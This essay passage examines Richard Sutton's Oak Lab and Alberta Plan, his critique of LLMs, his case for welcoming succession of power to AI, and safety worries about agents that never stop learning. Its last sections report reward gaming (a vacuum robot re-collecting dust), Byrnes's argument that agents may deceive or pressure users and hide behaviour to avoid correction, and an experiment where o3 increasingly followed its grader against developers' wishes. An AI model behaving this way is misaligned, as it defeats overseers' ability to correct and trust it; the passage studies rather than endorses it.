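On 13 July 2026, Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Sutton explained that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas (Cole, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

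The company's first research post returns to Step 1 and the open question of whether IDBD, Sutton's 1992 method for learning step sizes, can work in deep networks. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the new version, NetworkIDBD. Plain gradient descent adjusts all the network's weights in response to each error, so it fits noise along with the signal. In Sutton and Javed's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the predictable pattern where plain gradient descent failed. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own tests, and the hard part will be getting the method to work in large networks on real data.

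Sutton was still raising money that month, according to *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026). His non-profit, OpenMind, has a joint project in Beijing, the "robot kindergarten", which aims to develop robots sturdy enough to learn by trial and error for months without breaking.

In his Shanghai speech in July, Sutton conceded that nobody can build OaK yet. 胡 reported him as saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. He cited an industry median of 2040 to 金, though AGI could arrive ten years earlier or twenty years later. In 2022 he had seen a one in four chance of roughly human-like AI by 2030, but even his shortest estimate now ends after that year. Four years into a plan meant to take five to ten, researchers have promising methods for parts of Steps 1 to 4, while the later steps exist mostly as designs and small demonstrations.

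### Are LLMs a starting point or a dead end?

Most of the industry has meanwhile focused on LLMs. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argues that an LLM learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. He says it has no goal in the world, because predicting the next word changes nothing outside the model, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say. He also argues that an LLM cannot learn from surprises after release, because its weights are fixed, and that it depends on human data, which will run out.

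The argument about goals fits the first stage of training much better than the later stages, in which developers now also use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. When Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that they are in some way given the goal of finding a proof.

The argument about fixed weights is stronger, though it has exceptions. Javed told Sequoia Capital that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, updates its autocomplete model from what users do, and he counts this as continual learning. But he objects that each update pools data from thousands of people, so one user can't teach the model something specific.

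Companies are trying to make more data artificially as the existing supply runs out. Sutton calls this "a big mistake", and Javed asks who would produce the data if all the engineers went on holiday. Javed seems right that, for a drone that has to navigate by echolocation, someone would first need to work out what good data looks like. In mathematics, however, a proof checker can keep separating good attempts from bad ones without an engineer.

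Sutton said in 2026 that LLMs both confirm the bitter lesson, because they turned enormous amounts of computation into ability, and violate it, because they rely on human text. He expects that reliance to hold them back eventually, but this forecast will come true only if something that learns from experience overtakes them. He also calls LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough and thinks they cover perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

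Patel accepts that most future computation will go into learning from experience. He thinks this learning should start with LLMs, because a system that can already approach a problem in reasonable ways will get some answers right, and reward can then improve it. A system that began with random guesses at an Olympiad problem might never receive any reward.

Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, and speculated that people get locked into that approach. Go gives him some support, since AlphaGo learned partly from human games and AlphaZero then beat it without them. But AlphaGo had already beaten the best human players, so starting from human games did not stop it from succeeding. A Go program can also easily play itself millions of times, while an agent that runs a business or treats patients can't practice that way.

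Sutton's own writing contains a better example for Patel of a system that began with human knowledge and still went on to learn from experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton predict that agents will learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on effects in the world instead of human raters' opinions. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning with a proof checker.

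Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the interview in *Animals vs Ghosts* (October 2025). He doubts that animals are a good model for learning from scratch, because a newborn zebra can run within an hour or so and cannot have learned this by trial and error. He credits evolution, and sees training on internet text as a crude but practical substitute for it. He compares LLMs to ghosts, a kind of mind distilled from human documents, and thinks they may differ from animals as planes do from birds. He also concedes to Sutton that people are involved at every stage of building an LLM, and that nobody has a pure learning algorithm that could learn from the world on its own.

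The zebra example is a good reason to give an agent a head start. It doesn't show that the head start should come from human text, because evolution worked by trial and error, which is closer to Sutton's method than to imitation. Sutton also wants a head start, but he would get it by copying an agent that has already learned from experience.

By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much training before release as they want, and that the big disagreement is about whether to stop training afterwards. He still doubts that anyone could simply switch on the new algorithms in an existing LLM, because they have to learn the step sizes along with the knowledge, so he would train a new foundation model from scratch. If he is right, Patel's starting point is sound in principle, but today's models are the wrong ones to start from. Whether the new algorithms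 can work in an existing LLM is a technical question about step sizes, and is much easier to test than whether an LLM "really" has goals.

### Can generative AI make discoveries?

Sutton went further in a 2026 speech, arguing that imitation falls short for science, according to The Decoder. He said generative AI can be extremely useful when it imitates something faster or more cheaply, but discovery requires a system to generate varied options, evaluate them and keep the ones that work. He was criticizing supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce the answers in its training examples.

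AI's mathematical results in 2026 look like a direct challenge to the plan. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result came with a machine-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and says an internal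 Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

These are novel discoveries by any ordinary standard. They don't quite refute Sutton, because reinforcement learning and search may account for them. Developers usually train such models further by reinforcement learning, and a model can try and reject many approaches before it settles on a proof. But this defence leaves his claim rather narrow. Even a purely supervised model, paired with a proof checker, would generate options, evaluate them and keep the ones that pass. If that combination doesn't count as pure generative AI, his claim is close to true by definition and tells us little about the systems companies build.

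Sutton also treats mathematics as a special case, because its rules are known. A proof checker determines exactly where each step leads, so a system can search for a proof without having to learn how an unfamiliar world works. This does limit what the results show about robots or businesses. But generations of mathematicians knew the same rules and did not find these proofs, so the description of LLMs as mimics of what people say no longer fits systems that prove new results.

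### Has any system learned a model and planned with it?

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said the field had "no instances" of a system that learns a model and then plans with it. He half-expected someone to produce a counterexample, and there are good ones.

DeepMind's MuZero, described by Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), learned a model that predicted the rewards, values and good moves that would follow from its actions, then used it to search through possible futures. It matched AlphaZero at Go and also played Atari games, without being given the rules of either. Dreamer, from Hafner and colleagues' *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), learns a model of its environment and improves its policy on short sequences that it generates with the model. It collected diamonds in the video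 game Minecraft without any human examples. Under the Alberta Plan, this kind of background practice counts as planning. Sutton's Dyna programs did something similar in small mazes around 1990.

The claim is therefore false if taken literally. Javed immediately narrowed it to say that no system does this "with self-discovered abstractions". He said the models people build for AI cover the next second or millisecond, while humans' own models are more abstract. MuZero and Dreamer fit his description of AI models, because their models advance one short time step at a time.

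MuZero also learned each game separately. When Patel raised this, Sutton answered that its designers never aimed for a single agent across games, and that the idea is general. He does see a wider weakness in that researchers have very few automatic methods for making what an agent learns in one state carry over well to another.

The experiment with two rooms and a doorway comes closer to what Javed wants, because the agent planned with a learned model of a whole trip. However, the researchers had picked out the doorway for it.

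## Why does Sutton welcome succession to AI, and is that view sound?

Sutton expects power and resources to pass from present-day humans to AI, or to humans who have augmented themselves with it. He calls this succession and thinks people should welcome it. The view is his own, and nothing in the Alberta Plan commits Bowling or Pilarski to it. The plan discusses the consequences of the research in two sentences on its first page. Sutton and his colleagues expect that understanding intelligence will profoundly affect the economy, society and individual lives. They grant that people can abuse any powerful technology, but are convinced that more far-sighted intelligence "will overall be good for the world". The plan contains no scheme for transferring power to AI, although some reports describe it as one, and a researcher could work on all twelve of its steps while rejecting succession.

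### The case that succession is inevitable

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton gave an argument with four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

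Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable. Patel accepted all four premises and the conclusion. Sutton presented the same premises that September in Shanghai, where he also said that some people and organisations stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

People do not agree on how to run the world, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that they cannot agree even on limits to AI. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on very little in 1963, yet they signed a treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

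Attempts to slow AI down in 2026 give Sutton some support. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly backed calls for greater caution, as Castro reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would let the US government block risky training, and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

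A company could also pause on its own. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) describes a company that halts its work on more capable models, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes if its rivals do not follow. He admits that such a conditional promise is hard to obtain, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies do not usually act on such evidence.

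Coordination is difficult, but one year's record is too little evidence to call it impossible. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposal, if it became law, would only delay superintelligence and perhaps make it safer. Sutton could still be right about the eventual outcome. A permanent limit would have to hold in every country for as long as the technology existed. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, could make such a limit harder to enforce, because inspectors can find a giant data centre much more easily than the 20-watt machine the company hopes to build.

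The premise that researchers will eventually work out intelligence is easier to accept, mostly because it sets no date. Human brains show that a physical system can be intelligent. Human level is not a natural place to stop either, since machines have already passed it in Go and have proved theorems that generations of mathematicians could not. Whether researchers will carry on depends on whether anyone can make them stop, so this premise is only as strong as the premise about coordination.

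### Does power go to the most intelligent?

The last premise is the weakest. The cleverest humans do not run the world, even though humans dominate other animals largely through intelligence. Wealth, law, numbers and luck also matter a great deal. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". The other parts include land, money, bodies and legal rights. People hold all of these at present, so an AI agent with no money of its own has to persuade someone to pay for what it needs.

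People may well agree to give AI more control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who observes that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goal, because those that do so succeed. A firm that lets an agent sign contracts may beat one that makes it wait for a manager. If every firm reasons this way, power could move to AI without any single decision to transfer it. This explains how AI could gain power more convincingly than intelligence alone does, but it depends on people's choices, and laws on what an agent may own or sign would affect those choices.

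The word "power" also covers very different outcomes. At a University of Toronto conference in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, said there was virtually no historical case of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton agreed and said he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance. But sailors and the animals they brought to Mauritius wiped out the dodo without intending to. A successor could likewise harm humans while pursuing something else.

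Together, the premises make some transfer of power likely but not inevitable over a long enough period, especially because Sutton counts augmented humans among the successors. They don't establish how fast it would happen or what would remain for everyone else, and most people would want to know both before deciding how to feel about it.

### Reasons to be glad

Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and he gave reasons for viewing it positively that are separate from his claim that it is inevitable. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so working out intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. That is a fair reason to value the research, but a society could gain this understanding without handing power to AI.

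Sutton's larger reason for welcoming succession comes from what he calls the point of view of the universe. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Two parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. AI is designed, so people can understand it and change it in new ways, and eventually AI systems will design other AI systems. Sutton counts this shift from replication to design as one of the four great stages of the universe, along with the formation of stars, planets and life.

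The change may be as momentous as Sutton says, but that does not make it good. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs also began a new stage in the history of life. The contrast between replication and design is also less sharp than he suggests. He complained in the same interview that LLMs are so complex that nobody really knows what information they have absorbed. The designers of an OaK agent would understand its learning rules, but the agent would find its own features and set its own subtasks, so they might, roughly like parents, have little idea what it had come to know.

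Sutton also says people can choose how to regard AI. They can see it as their offspring and celebrate its achievements, or see it as something alien and be horrified. He finds it odd that such a strong feeling could be a matter of choice.

Patel answered that kinship does little to settle whether we should welcome our successors. The Nazis were human, he said, but anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing them power. He added that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change was being offered.

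Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He thinks the current situation is "pretty bad" and humanity's record far from perfect, so he is open to change. He warned that humans should not feel entitled to a good future just because they were here first, and suggested that people work on things closer to them, such as their families. Insisting that the whole future go the way one wants seemed to him rather aggressive and likely to cause conflict.

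This answer is reasonable for someone with a plan for the next thousand years but poor for Patel, who wanted to give AI sound values as parents teach a child to be honest, without dictating the child's career. An engineer about to switch on an agent has far more control over it than a citizen has over nuclear weapons. In reinforcement learning, the engineer chooses the reward. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that this does not stop parents from bringing up their children. Sutton accepted the comparison and added that change should be voluntary.

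That condition is the most attractive part of his view, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest. If people can refuse succession, it is not inevitable. Perhaps Sutton means that each person can decline to be augmented while others go ahead. By his fourth premise, however, those others will then gain power, and the people who declined will have little say in what happens next.

Sutton welcomes succession without wishing for human extinction. When the Sequoia Capital interviewers asked him in 2026 whether humans would become irrelevant, he said he did not think so at all, and that the world would become more interesting for them. The "AI successionists" whom Sigal Samuel described in Vox, by contrast, would hand the world to AI even if humans died out. Torres (2026) quotes that description in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* and objects that the label leaves out another group,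 who reject alien successors but want transformed versions of themselves to replace the human species. Sutton's phrase "AI or augmented humans" covers both kinds of successor, and the difference between them may not matter much to someone who wants to remain an ordinary human.

### Cooperation without a central authority

In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton compares the politics of AI to the politics of people, and says that both should avoid centralised control based on fear and seek decentralised cooperation. Traders in a market cooperate in this way. They don't share a goal, but each gains from dealing with the others.

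At the Toronto conference, he applied the idea to AI systems. As Rifat tells it, Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. He thinks some AI agents could have their own goals without causing a catastrophe, because people with different goals mostly live together in peace. In his view, these agents might in certain contexts be more like citizens than tools, and keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. He did not think every system should have such freedom, and gave self-driving cars as an exception.

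Sutton has good reason to distrust central control, because an authority strong enough to control all AI would be extremely dangerous in the hands of a tyrant, and its mistakes would affect everyone at once. Javed offers some technical support for expecting many minds. Two of the largest systems in the world could not fully model each other, because they would be equally complex, so no single system could learn everything.

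But a world with many minds can still have a single centre of power if one company owns them all. Cooperation among humans also depends on conditions that AI may not meet. Humans have roughly similar abilities, need each other's work, and can be sent to prison. An AI citizen could copy itself a million times before an election. Sutton has considered copying, but mainly as a danger to the AI. He told Patel that an agent might send out copies to learn about distant subjects and then absorb what they learned, but that this knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals and take over the agent's mind. He expects such corruption to become a major concern.

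Markets and democracies handle cheats and bullies with courts and police, which are to some extent central authorities. Sutton does not explain what would restrain cheats and bullies among agents much more capable than any police force. If power does go to the most intelligent, a society of many agents may not stay balanced for long.

### How this differs from handoverism

In late 2026 a related argument began over "handoverism". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI and let it decide the species' future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose the direction for itself and for humanity, if people could build one and satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were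 good. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and where most of humanity would get to consent.

The dispute reached the wider press on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said some employees thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems once this was safe. Supporters pointed to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer. Amodei rejected the report the same day. Castro quotes him as saying that society should never sacrifice self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern people and letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Altman had already called a gradual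 handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

Sutton's view does not imply handoverism, because a single AI that ruled everyone, however kindly, would be the sort of central control he opposes. Alexander's proposal depends on people first making sure that the AI's values are good, whereas Sutton doubts that there is an agreed set of values to check against and relies on many agents restraining one another. His version carries less risk from one bad ruler, but it has no stage at which humans can inspect their successors and reject them.

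Under both views, ordinary people would no longer have the final say, and people who hold either view believe nobody can prevent this. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want a handover but saw no other future for humanity after superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks the proposed alternatives, apart from not building superintelligence at all, are either worse or too unstable to last. His objection about instability also applies to decentralised cooperation, and Sutton has not yet answered it in detail.

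### Agents that change after testing

An agent built to the Alberta Plan raises a more technical worry, whatever one thinks of succession, because it tries to maximise reward and never stops learning. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns +1 for each gram of dust it collects and passes every safety test in the factory. Six months later it discovers that it can tip out its dustbin and collect the same dust again. Ordinary cleaning might yield 20 grams a day, while the trick yields 200. This does increase its reward, so the robot has not malfunctioned. The factory tests could not have revealed the problem because the robot had not yet learned the trick. With a frozen system, engineers at least know that the weights they tested are the weights in use.

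In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton accept that agents which pursue long-term goals on their own will give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which move away from human data may be harder to interpret. They also see three safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware fails or society changes, and can notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it. People can correct a bad reward function step by step, so an agent told to make paperclips gets a new goal long before it uses up the Earth's resources. Finally, gaining experience in the physical world takes time, as in a drug trial, and this may limit how quickly AI can improve AI.

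Silver and Sutton sketch how the correction might work. In their example, a user asks for help getting fitter, and a neural network turns measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. If the user is unhappy with the results, that feedback changes how the network combines the measurements. They do not claim this guarantees perfect alignment.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn by reinforcement, but he objects that an agent trained to obtain good feedback from users will seek it by any means that works, including deceiving or pressuring them if it is capable enough. Most people don't treat each other this way, which Byrnes credits largely to innate social drives. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would produce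 equivalent drives in a machine.

Silver and Sutton seem to be right about weak agents. The vacuum cleaner's owner will notice the dust on the floor, and a programmer can change the reward to count only dust that the robot has not collected before. Byrnes is right about agents that understand the people who correct them. Such an agent can plan, so it can predict that a change of goal will reduce its reward under the present goal, and it may hide the behaviour that would prompt the change. The natural brake is not much help here either, because it applies to drug trials but hardly at all to mathematics and software, where agents can try out ideas as fast as the computers allow.

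An experiment from July 2026 shows that this concern is more than theoretical. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it followed. With more training, the model more often did what it believed would score well, even against the wishes of its users or developers.

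The experiment used language models, which had been trained on a lot of text about graders and developers before the reinforcement learning began. An Alberta Plan agent would start without any concept of graders or developers and might take a long time to form one, so the result does not transfer directly. However, the agent would pursue reward throughout its existence, and it would keep learning, so there would be no final version to test. Engineers could save a copy of its weights every night, test the copy, and go back to the last one that passed if something went wrong. That would catch some problems early, but going back would erase whatever the agent had learned since that copy was saved.
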